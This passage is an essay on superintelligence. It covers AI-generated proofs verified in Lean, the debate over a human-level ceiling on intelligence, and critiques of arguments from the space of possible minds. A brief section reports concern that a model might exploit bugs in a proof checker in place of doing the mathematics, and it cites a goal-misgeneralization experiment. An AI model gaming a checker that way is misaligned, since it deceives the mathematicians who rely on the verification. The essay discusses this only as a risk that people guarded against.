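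The successes are also selected from a larger number of attempts. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's models solved under 10% of the problems they were given in October. That rate matters a lot for judging how often AI succeeds, but a single original result is enough to refute the claim that programs *cannot* originate anything.

A more serious doubt is how far the ability extends. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) suggests that it may not reach much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects it to spread further. He wrote, in a post reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you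 can definitely test". The two views differ less than they seem to, because a proof can be tested far more definitely than a wedding plan.

### How people checked the proofs

Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which mathematicians can write an argument so precisely that a computer can check every step. Williams thinks that is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. People can know that the argument is correct without following it, but they have to make sure that the theorem in the code is the one everyone cares about.

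Volunteers had done both within a day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the steps. The mathematician Rubinstein ran his own check of all 175,187 files and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP also have Lean versions.

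Checkers are programs and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding these bugs during 2026, and that some people began to wonder whether a model might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He had never seen a model do this unasked, but he had written a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The volunteers used it on Alpöge's code.

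The guarantee behind that checker depends on assuming standard set theory, which bears on the argument of Lucas and Penrose. People proved from other assumptions that Lean's logic was sound, rather than simply seeing that it was, and a machine can prove it the same way.

The checking is also relevant to Yudkowsky's four advantages. Lean's checker is an ordinary program, and it reads 17 million lines without getting bored or skipping a step. Claude is not reliable in that way, but it can write proofs for Lean to check. Aaronson noted on 20 November that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed to be withdrawn, while several without one had been. So on their own, the models make mathematical mistakes that their makers miss.

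Understanding the proof will take longer. Rubinstein is writing a guide to it for human readers, with help from several AI models. His 265-page draft of 22 November still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright.

### Errors and editing

Withdrawn proofs do not fit the stereotype of the infallible computer. Even when an AI's proof is correct, the paper presenting it can be careless. In the messages that Aaronson published, Moshkovitz complained that the unique games paper's citations were often irrelevant and that it was too badly written to follow without help from an AI.

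Turing expected intelligent machines to make mistakes. In a 1947 lecture he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Three years later he explained that a machine that draws conclusions from limited evidence must sometimes draw wrong ones.

He also foresaw a problem with the last of the four advantages, that people can configure a program however they like. In 1950 he proposed that programmers build something like a child's mind and teach it, rather than write an adult mind, and he predicted that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it. Developers of today's trained models are in the same position. They can change any weight, which in the narrowest sense makes a model as configurable as any program, but they rarely know which weights to change to correct a particular mistake.

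## Why human limits are said not to bind other minds

Sceptics also argue from the limits of human minds. The human-level ceiling is the hypothesis that no mind, or at least no machine, can think much better than the best humans. It would explain why nobody has met a mind that does.

Yudkowsky argued against it in Part III of the 2002 paper. Put in order, his reasoning has five steps:

1. Natural selection built the human brain, and it cannot plan ahead or redesign from scratch.
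2. General intelligence is recent, so natural selection has had little time to refine it.
3. We find intelligence at our own level because the first species able to ask about it is the one asking. The level need not be special in any other way.
4. A limit on what evolution can do with neurons need not hold for what engineers can do with computer hardware.
5. A limit on all minds that fell exactly at our level would therefore be a coincidence, and we should not expect one without evidence.

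### Evolution, timing and coincidence

Programmers sometimes reorganise a program from top to bottom without changing what it does, which they call refactoring. Yudkowsky wrote that "evolution never refactors its code". Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at once, so two changes that help together but do harm separately will almost never spread. His example is the genetic code. DNA spells out proteins in three-letter words, and there are 64 possible words for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. An engineer would use the spare words for new amino acids. Evolution has hardly touched them, because changing the meaning of one word would garble every protein that already uses it. (There are small exceptions. In about two dozen human proteins, our cells read one of the stop signals as a twenty-first amino acid.)

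Although evolution cannot redesign the brain, it can still make small improvements. Yudkowsky himself expected the brain to contain a huge number of small optimisations. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a sceptic can reasonably suspect that it is close to the best available trade-off between ability, size and energy use.

But the best trade-off depends on the constraints. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book that restates the case, attributes the level of human intelligence partly to slow neurons and partly to the limit that a primate's birth canal places on skull size. A data centre has no such limit on its size, and it can draw a million times as much power as a brain. Even if the brain were the best possible design for an ape, we could infer little from that about the best possible design for a mind that runs in a data centre.

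Trained models raise a different difficulty for step 1, because no engineer plans them part by part, and gradient descent has no more foresight than natural selection. Engineers can still throw away a network's layout and train a new one from scratch, so there is a contrast with evolution, but it is smaller than the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

Step 2 depends on how slowly evolution builds complicated things. Yudkowsky put the age of modern humans at 50,000 to 100,000 years, which he thought was long enough for evolution to favour some existing variants over others but too short for it to build complex new machinery. Suppose an eye needs five parts, and the gene for each is independently present in 20% of a population. Only one individual in 3,125 will have a complete eye. Each part therefore has to become nearly universal before anything that depends on it can spread, and that takes many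 generations.

The sceptic can draw the opposite conclusion. If human brains have stayed about the same for fifty thousand years, perhaps they have reached a plateau. Yudkowsky answered that even a long stagnation would be evidence only about evolution working with neurons, which is step 4. So step 2 explains why there might be room for improvement, but not how much.

An analogy for step 3 is a group of hikers who climb a hill in thick fog and phone home as soon as they get a signal. They will call from the height where the signal begins, whether the hill goes up another ten metres or another thousand, so their family cannot work out from the call how much further there is to climb. In the same way, the first species able to wonder about the limits of intelligence will be just above the level that wondering requires.

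If we don't know where the limit of intelligence lies, it could also be just above the human level. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, made this point in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his site The Technium. He thought it likely that intelligence is finite, as temperature and speed seem to be, and asked, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" Step 3 provides no such evidence. In the earlier arithmetic, it pushes q towards 1 and so leaves the sceptic's probability unchanged.

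The usual objection to step 4 is that brains may be better hardware. In 2002 Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He thought that a brain had far more raw computing power than any supercomputer of the time, and that neurons had built-in support for recognising patterns which might take a great deal of computing power to imitate. Kelly added that computers are equivalent to one another only if you ignore time and memory. In real time, a mind's material affects which kinds of thinking it does well, so he expected that only something like human tissue would think much as humans do. He may be right, but it follows that silicon minds will be unlike ours, which the advocate also believes. It gives no reason to expect them to share our limits.

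That leaves the coincidence in step 5. If the limit on intelligence could lie anywhere in a wide range, and nothing connects it to us, it is unlikely to fall in the narrow stretch humans occupy. This reasoning is sensible, but it has at least three weak points.

One limitation of the argument from coincidence is that it only makes a ceiling *exactly* at our level unlikely, whereas a superintelligence would have to be far above us. Kelly also asked whether the limits might be only a short distance away, and the argument has much less force against a ceiling somewhat above Einstein's level.

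Human performance can also be the ceiling when a task is easy enough for people to master completely. A bright child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no superintelligence will ever play it better. The ceiling is at human level because the game is simple, so this is not an astonishing coincidence. The argument for superintelligence requires the fields that matter to be more like chess, where programs play better than any person. Mathematics evidently is, since the proofs of November 2026 went beyond anything people had managed.

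The argument's most serious weakness is that the limit on AI might be connected to human limits after all. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes limits on intelligence itself, limits on how much intelligence a given quantity of resources can support, and earlier limits that come from the particular AI that starts the process. Yudkowsky's claim that a limit near the human level would be a coincidence concerns limits on minds in general. But a language model learns from human writing, and if it was trained only to predict what people would write, there is an obvious reason other than coincidence for it to end up near the human level.

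This would limit one way of training, and developers have ways around it. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player without training on human games. Developers likewise reward language models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and the model needs no human solution to copy. It is less clear how to do this for history or diplomacy, so human data could influence models for much longer in those fields.

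### The 2002 list of advantages

The five steps mostly remove reasons to believe in a ceiling. As a positive reason to expect minds beyond it, Yudkowsky listed advantages that minds-in-general might have over us. He called them potential advantages, and trained models now have some of them.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI with a built-in sense for code might outdo human programmers while its general intelligence was still fairly low, because humans have a large part of the brain for vision and nothing similar for programs. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who puts down one pixel at a time. Language models have become strong programmers without being given a separate sense for code, which they process as they process prose, as a sequence of word fragments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists a project that used AI to translate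 a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and another in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them.

Humans cannot watch themselves store a memory, let alone observe their neurons. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that could inspect and adjust these parts of itself. Trained models mostly lack this advantage. A running model normally cannot inspect its own weights, and its explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong.

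*More hardware.* An AI project that shows promise can buy more computers, and nobody can buy a bigger brain. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a sum. From *Australopithecus* to modern humans, brain size tripled relative to body size, and the front part of the brain doubled again relative to what we would expect in a primate with a brain our size. That makes a sixfold increase, and it took about five million years. At the rate then usual for computers, a doubling every 18 months, the same increase takes

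log₂ 6 × 1.5 years ≈ 2.585 × 1.5 years ≈ 3.9 years.

The arithmetic is right. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues give, computing power per dollar grows sixfold in about 4.4 years (at 1.5 times a year), and the computing power behind the largest training runs grows sixfold in about 1.3 years (at 4 times a year).

Fourfold growth each year for ten years is about a millionfold increase, or nearly eight successive sixfold increases. AI has improved enormously in that time, but hardly by eight times the step from *Australopithecus* to us. Evolution was rewiring the brain as well as enlarging it, and Yudkowsky granted that intelligence is more a matter of software than of hardware. Trained models can benefit from more hardware. Extra chips let an existing model run faster, work longer on a problem or run in more copies, but making the network itself bigger usually requires more training.

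Yudkowsky expected AIs to share memories and skills directly, and suggested that the line between an individual and a group might be a peculiarity of human thinking. He wrote that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. On his account, people work in teams because they can't merge into one big human.

Models have this advantage during training. Developers run copies of a network on thousands of chips, give each copy different data and combine the resulting adjustments to the weights, so every copy learns from all the data. This pooling largely stops after release. AI agents that work as a team usually exchange ordinary text, much as people do, and what one agent learns on a job does not change the weights of the others.

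The brain's serial speed is limited because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. A computer chip can carry out billions of steps in sequence in that time, and at two billion it is ten million times faster. According to *Plenty of Room Above Us*, the brain cannot rapidly do any calculation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence. This fits with face recognition, which takes about half a second and so leaves time for only about a hundred firings in a row. The chapter also gives a figure for signal speed, which can be about four million times higher in a machine than along a nerve. That figure is the speed of light divided by 75 metres a second, so the ratio is lower for real wires, where signals travel slower than light.

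A trained model retains only a small part of that ten-million-fold speed advantage. If it has 100 billion weights and uses all of them, it needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce each word fragment. Even with chips that do many operations at once, most of the speed is used up imitating something as parallel as a brain. Models still write far faster than people and can work through thousands of intermediate steps before they answer.

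Results on the other items are mixed. Models now write short programs during a task and use the results, as Yudkowsky hoped. He also expected freedom from the cravings that evolution gave humans. Models don't crave sugar, but training gives them other bad habits, such as guessing instead of indicating uncertainty. One item, "everything evolution just didn't think of", is too open-ended to check. The last item, strong self-improvement, would add to all the others.

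### One scale or many

Kelly thought it was a basic mistake to treat intelligence as a single scale with a human level somewhere on it, as the argument so far has done. He asked readers to try ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. We have no scientific way to do this, because each animal is good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could. Kelly concluded that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that AIs will differ from us but won't rank above us.

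Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a paper dated 1 April, make fun of this type of argument by applying it to size. They ask what it would mean for a machine to be larger than a human, since it could be taller, heavier, greater in volume, or larger on any of infinitely many other measures. They conclude that any future machine will surely be larger than a human on some measures and smaller on others, so the idea of a larger-than-human machine is too ill-defined even to be false.

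The joke works because a container ship is larger than a person on every measure anyone cares about. If one thing beats another on all of them, we don't need to agree on how to weigh the measures. So the many dimensions of intelligence don't prevent a machine from exceeding us in each one.

Kelly's second point, which the parody doesn't address, was that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. This is often true of two designs with the same resources. But a superintelligence only has to beat people, and it can have far more resources than a brain. A professional camera takes better pictures than a modern phone, which also has to serve as a map and a calculator, but the phone is better at all three jobs than most of the separate devices people carried in 1980.

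In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the most careful case against a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are vast numbers of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. One formula could give a machine an overall score of 3.56, and an equally plausible formula could give it a very different score.

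Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence is superhuman in some areas and poor in others, and it sometimes makes mistakes that hardly any person would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They warn that such a mistake does not show that the system is stupid. People fall for optical illusions, which might seem just as ridiculous to a creature immune to them. They also caution that a high score on an IQ test does not show that an AI can do the other things that people with high scores can do.

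This helps the advocate in one way. If there is no single scale, there is no single human level at which AI must stop, and the sceptic has to claim a separate limit for each ability. Yudkowsky had also written that there were no grounds for expecting an AI to have a humanlike balance of skills. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will outperform us in virtually all intellectual tasks. They expect people to keep some areas of strength as long as machines are built differently from brains.

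Machines seem likely to remain poor in some areas, but how much this matters depends on which areas they are. Most people would call a machine a superintelligence if it was far better than us at science, engineering and strategy, even if it remained poor at judging cluttered photographs. The label would be wrong if it also remained poor at noticing its own mistakes, or at carrying a project through for a year.

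### Are human minds general?

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about a related question, whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that the generality of the human mind is an illusion. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, 2025).

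LeCun gave the example of chess, saying that people are terrible at it compared with machines because we don't have enough memory to search all the possible sequences of moves. Hassabis answered that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that in principle a brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data.

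Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They write that Magnus Carlsen, probably the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. They think we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. They reply to Hassabis that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because real brains handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

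The two sides agree on most of the facts. Both accept that people can learn a remarkable range of things and that finite memory holds us back, and much of what remains is a dispute about the word "general". (Whether a brain's ability in principle to compute anything means that no mind could be of a higher kind is a separate matter.)

LeCun's position is the stronger objection to a human-level ceiling. If evolution specialised us for survival, it would be odd if we were also as good as anything can be at physics or chess. He attributes our weakness at chess to a shortage of memory, which a machine need not share, and this is what the repaired argument about a limit L requires.

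Goldfeder and colleagues think that specialised systems will beat general ones. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning method is best for every problem because the assumptions that help it on some problems hurt it equally on others. But the theorem counts all logically possible problems equally, and most of them have no pattern to find. The real world is full of patterns, and a method that exploits the common ones can do well at a great many real tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues clearly don't believe that AI must stop at the human level, since their proposed goal for the field is an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we can do, though they object to calling such a system general.

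### How long AI takes to cross the human range

Yudkowsky also wrote that there were "no current grounds for expecting AI to spend an extended period" in the human range of general intelligence. He predicted that AI could remain below or above our level for a long time, but not at it. Asked in 2008 whether computers will ever be as smart as humans, Vinge suggested the answer "Yes, but only briefly," which *Plenty of Room Above Us* quotes.

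People often support this prediction by pointing to the similarity of human brains. They argue that the brains of a village idiot and Einstein are nearly identical compared with a mouse's, so the gap in intelligence between the two men must be small, and AI should cross it quickly.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains what is wrong with this inference. Grace describes a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. Someone whose homemade car is nearly as fast as the slowest of them should not expect it to reach rocket speeds by the end of the week. The slow rocket car may have a broken fuel tank, which could be fixed in an afternoon, whereas the homemade car has no rocket. Similarly, much of the difference between people may come from harmful mutations in a shared design, and this would be no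 evidence of how hard the design is to build. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living person's, yet AI surpassed the abilities of a dead person years ago and did not then advance quickly through the rest of the human range.

The historical record supports her. In *The range of human intelligence*, the research group AI Impacts argued that the human range is wide. Chess ratings on the Elo scale run from about 800 for a beginner to over 2,800 for a world champion. The formula behind the ratings is

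weaker player's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400)),

so with a gap of 2,000 points, the beginner should expect about one point from every 100,000 games. In 2020 the group published histories of how long machines took to cross the range in chess, Go, English draughts, image classification and the video game StarCraft.

| Task | Stretch of the human range | Time AI took |
| --- | --- | --- |
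| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Image classification | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

In chess, machines were at beginner level almost as soon as they could play, so nearly all the work of improving them took place within the human range. This is the opposite of what you would expect from the comparison with the mouse. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), found the record very convincing and wondered how to reconcile it with the common-sense appeal of Yudkowsky's argument.

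The record is limited. Most of the cases are games, as AI Impacts points out, and the crossing was much faster in the one that isn't. The group also warns that past crossing times will be a less useful guide if AI starts to improve itself quickly. Yudkowsky's prediction was about general intelligence, which none of these systems had.

Language models are a better test. In mathematics, they took about four years to get from unreliable sums to the Riemann hypothesis. That is very fast compared with chess, but slow compared with the picture of an AI that passes from idiot to genius before anyone notices. Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated how long AI would take to cross that range, but he did not withdraw his view of how much room there is above it.

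Scores across many subjects have risen quickly too. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions that specialists in many fields wrote to test AI. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools such as web search.

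The rise is real, though the two numbers exaggerate it somewhat. The exam's makers removed questions that the models of the time could already answer, which guaranteed low scores at the start, and the later model had tools. The exam also cannot show when AI crossed the human range, because it has no human range like the one in chess. A specialist in ancient inscriptions may do well on one question and have no idea about the next, on organic chemistry. Nobody alive could score 74% alone, so the models' breadth of knowledge is well beyond any individual's.

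The exam also leaves out most of what a job involves. Every question has a short answer that somebody already knows. A scientist has to choose which question to ask, notice after three months that the approach is failing, and persuade colleagues to try another. A plumber has to do much of their thinking while working under a sink. A high scorer could be good or bad at any of this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel gave the same warning about IQ tests.

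If AI won't pass through a broadly humanlike phase, the prediction that it will spend only a short time in the human range is hard to score, because that time has no clear beginning or end. Models had more general knowledge than any person before they could reliably do long sums, and they could prove new theorems while they still made mistakes that a child would catch. We can often say when AI matched people at a given skill and when it surpassed them, but those dates differ by years from one skill to another.

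## What the size of the space of possible minds shows

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* presents a map of possible minds. The map is a good reminder that people are a poor guide to what minds can be like, but it is much less useful for judging whether any possible mind far exceeds ours or which minds we are likely to build.

### The map

All humans fit into one tiny dot in the sphere of possible minds, because members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ much. An ellipse around the dot contains transhuman minds, which might be much smarter than us but would still be people in some sense we could recognise. A wider region contains posthuman minds, meaning anything a transhuman might grow into. The rest of the sphere is for minds-in-general, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman.

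The sphere of possible minds lies within a larger space of optimisation processes, which produce complex designs or strategies whether or not they think. Natural selection lies outside the sphere, and arguably so does AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky called AIXI "awfully stupid" for a mind of infinite power, saying it couldn't recognise itself in a mirror. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked in the comments whether anyone had proved this, and said he would treat it as an opinion until he saw a proof.

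The map is a sketch, and nobody measured its regions. In another version, which Yampolskiy quotes in his survey, the ring around the humans contains all biological life instead of transhumans.

Yudkowsky used the map to explain why "What will Artificial Intelligences be like?" is a trick question. It treats AIs as a natural group, like humans, who share a brain design. He compared having a word for AI to having a word for everything that isn't a duck. He pointed out that animals, plants and bacteria all use nearly the same molecular machine, ATP synthase, to make their cells' fuel. It has hardly changed in two billion years because so many other genes came to depend on it. AIs need not share any such inheritance, so two of them might be "less similar to each other than you are to a petunia".

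One commenter, Phil Goetz, agreed that the space of minds is very large but rejected this comparison. ATP synthase is a building block, and the same Lego bricks can make very different things. *Hamlet* and an English restaurant menu both contain the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like the menu than like a Russian novel. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky's point was about evolution, which locks old parts in place, while AI designers don't have to keep them. That is a fair reading, but it shows only that AI designs can differ. Most of today's language models are in fact variations on one network design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

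Somebody else asked, "What do you mean by a mind?" The essay gives no rule, though it counts human brains as minds, excludes evolution and leaves AIXI undecided. A loose definition can settle the argument by itself. Yudkowsky complained about people who define "mind" to exclude anything that doesn't think their way, but a definition that includes nearly everything has the same problem. Yampolskiy defines a mind as an intelligence that exists in some working form and has knowledge about its environment. He then considers counting a universal Turing machine, a bare computer that can run any program, as a mind, and the simplest standard one he knows of has 22 instructions.

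### The counting step

In his argument from the map, Yudkowsky considers only the minds that somebody could specify in a trillion bits or less. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, enough for a language model with about 60 billion 16-bit weights. There are about two to the trillionth power ways to fill those bits, a number with some 301 billion digits. Yudkowsky argues that any claim that *all* these minds have some property therefore has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and that any claim that *at least one* of them has it gets as many chances to be true.

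Most strings of bits don't describe a mind at all, so the true number of chances is smaller, though presumably still enormous. To see why the number seems to matter, suppose that each mind has a one-in-a-million chance of being an exception to some rule, independently of the others. With ten million minds, the chance that there are no exceptions is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 1/22,000.

With a number of minds that takes 301 billion digits to write, it is as good as zero.

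The weak point is the word "independently". Turing proved, for example, that no program can always predict whether a program will stop. For any mind M that always gives an answer, we can write a program that gets M's prediction of whether the program itself will stop, and then does the opposite, so M is wrong. The proof works for any such M, so the number of minds makes no difference. A commenter on the 2008 essay gave this example, and added that the limit applies to everything that computes and so teaches us little about minds in particular.

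Sorting is a simpler example. Suppose you want to put five parcels of different weights in order, using a balance that compares two at a time. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. Each weighing has two possible results, so six weighings can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 orders, which isn't enough, while seven can distinguish up to 128. A mind could find the order in fewer than seven weighings by luck, but no mind can guarantee it.

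Seven weighings are also enough. You can weigh A against B and C against D, then weigh the heavier parcel of each pair against the other. Suppose A is lighter than B, and B and C are both lighter than D. You can then place E among A, B and D with two more weighings, by comparing it with B first. Placing C takes at most another two, since you only have to compare it with the parcels lighter than D, and there are at most three of those. A child who follows these instructions does as well as any superintelligence could.

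A large number of possible minds also doesn't guarantee that one of them has a given property. There are infinitely many fractions, but none gives exactly 2 when squared. Similarly, if there were a ceiling on intelligence just above Einstein's level, no possible mind would be far more intelligent than Einstein. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he wrote that some mind has almost any "logically consistent" property you care to imagine. But the sceptic is asking whether a far better mind is consistent with logic and with physics.

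The commenter who gave Turing's result as an example also noticed that the counting step is convincing when the property corresponds to a particular bit in the mind's description, and much less so for higher-level properties. For example, some possible chess program resigns every Tuesday, because you can add a line to any chess program that makes it do so. But you can't make the program a better physicist by adding a line that tells it to be one. So the size of the space is a good reason to expect minds with strange habits and preferences, which are often easy to add, but a poor reason to expect minds with extraordinary abilities.

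The argument depends very little on the number itself. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* repeats the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices instead of a trillion bits, and a related page on LessWrong uses a million. These numbers differ enormously, but nobody who uses the argument draws a weaker conclusion from the smaller ones.

### Are most possible minds smarter than ours?

In *Artificial Fun*, a paper on whether very long-lived minds would run out of things to enjoy, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) draw a stronger conclusion from the map. They treat the space of minds as the set of all possible methods of thinking, and note that human minds can carry out only a limited number of them. From this they conclude that "the majority of possible minds is more intelligent than human minds".

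The conclusion doesn't follow. A pianist can play only a small fraction of all possible sequences of notes, but most of the others are noise. Similarly, a method of thinking that no human brain could carry out might be worse than ours, or useless. An earlier paper by Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox describes the idea that human minds are only a small part of the space of possible minds as another Copernican revolution, one that removes humans from the centre of that space. But removing humans from the centre doesn't show that most other minds are better than ours.

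The word "majority" is also a problem. In his survey, Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by starting with a mind whose favourite number is 1, then copying it and changing the favourite number to 2, then 3, and so on. In a second proof, each new mind pauses a nanosecond longer than the previous one after every step of its thinking. Both proofs work if you accept his definitions, but the same method gives infinitely many minds as clever as a hamster and infinitely many as clever as Newton, so you can use it to produce any majority you like.

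The proportion you find in an infinite set depends on the order in which you count. When you count the whole numbers in their usual order, the share that are even approaches one half. But if you list them as 2, 4, 1, 6, 8, 3 and so on, with two even numbers before each odd one, the share approaches two thirds, although every whole number still appears exactly once.

Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits makes the set finite, but the answer still depends on how we count. Suppose we count every string of exactly a trillion bits that works as a mind. A short program leaves most of the bits unused, and we could fill those with anything without changing how it thinks. If one mind needs 1,000 fewer bits than another, it therefore appears 2^1,000 times as often, or about 10^301 times. Counted this way, most minds are versions of the shortest programs that qualify, which would be bare computers if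 those count as minds.

A stricter definition would not settle the matter either, because short programs can solve very hard problems if they have unlimited time. A few pages of code could play perfect chess by examining every possible game, but the program would not choose a move within the lifetime of the universe. Yampolskiy writes that physical limits rule out such methods for most real problems. So the space contains a great many minds that can be specified as programs but could never do anything in practice.

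Even with an agreed definition of a mind, it might be impossible to count the programs that are minds. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem applies if being a mind depends on how a program behaves. Yampolskiy suggests avoiding the problem by putting an arbitrary time limit on the test, but the result would then again depend on the limit.

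### Minds we could build

To say what fraction of minds has some property, you need a measure, a rule for how much each mind or region of mind-space counts. The AI researcher Nora Belrose asked people to stop describing mind-space as "enormously broad" until they could explain how they arrived at a measure that wasn't "totally arbitrary".

A puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand shows how much the choice can matter. The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* applies it to AI. Suppose you draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a straight line across the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The probability is 1/3 if you pick the line's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you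 pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. All three are reasonable ways to pick a random line, so the question has no answer until you say how you will pick it.

The same is true of a "random mind". In practice, nobody picks minds at random, as Goertzel argued against Bostrom and Yudkowsky in his 2015 review. He remembered people at Yudkowsky's institute saying that a random mind from mind-space would almost surely not care about humans. Goertzel thought that might well be true, but that a mind people had designed and taught would not be random, and neither would its descendants. He compared the worry to fearing something that physics technically allows but nobody worries about, such as your head spontaneously reassembling itself into a robotic three-headed chicken.

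Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the mistake to one that creationists make. They calculate that a working protein is extremely unlikely to form by pure chance, and conclude that it can't have evolved. But evolution builds on what already works. The proteins our eyes use to detect red and green are about 96% alike, so it is fairly easy to get one by modifying the other, and the number of useless proteins hardly matters. Gyges argues that AI developers also search outwards from where they are, using human data and earlier models, so the minds they can reach matter, not the number of possible minds.

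The comments on the essay on Bertrand's puzzle include a similar example, about all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. The commenter guesses that hardly any of these organisms would have legs, since most would be blobs of brain. If you reasoned only from the count, you would be astonished that real animals as clever as mice so often have legs. Natural selection favours legs because animals have to move around.

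A commenter defended a weaker version of the argument. The commenter argued that there may be no single correct measure, but that minds friendly to humans are very rare on almost all of the more natural ones, and that making them common would require building a lot of specific information into the measure. The essay's author agreed that this is some evidence, but thought it should count for less the further the measure is from how people train AI.

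Training supplies that kind of specific information, since people wrote most of the words that a language model learns from, but it doesn't guarantee the result that developers want. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end. Putting the coin in random places in about 2% of the training levels largely fixed this. Countless bizarre rules would have fitted the original training equally well, but the AI learned one of the two simplest, which was the wrong one. Knowing how many rules were possible would not have helped anyone predict that.

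### How advocates have used the map

Advocates can reply that the map was meant only to stop people from generalising over all of mind design space. The 2008 essay supports them, since its stated moral is to resist that temptation. Yudkowsky thought that people mostly generalise by imagining themselves in the other mind's place, and he wanted them instead to work out what a particular mind would do from how it is made.

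Arbital grants that we can still ask what most mind designs are like. It also suggests that because there are so many possible designs, we may be able to find one without a property we dislike, even if most designs have it.

Gyges thinks this modest reading is a retreat, and that advocates have long used the map to argue that disaster is nearly certain. The evidence for this is mixed. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing with the galaxy that we see as worthwhile. (A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them.) That may be true, but it applies to real AI only if training resembles a random draw, and he gave no reason in that sentence to think it does.

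Gyges also quotes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which describes a mature AI's preferences as "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however people trained it. Gyges treats the phrase as a technical term for a probability of practically zero, which would only make sense as a comparison of the sizes of two spaces. This reads too much into the phrase. The book also argues from the way training works, and that argument doesn't depend on the size of mind-space.

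*Artificial Fun* is a clearer case of inferring too much from the map of possible minds, as is the end of Yampolskiy's survey, where he proposes a new science of minds called intellectology. One of its tasks would be to find out how minds are distributed across the space of possible designs. Nobody knows this yet, but he already expects intellectology to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds".

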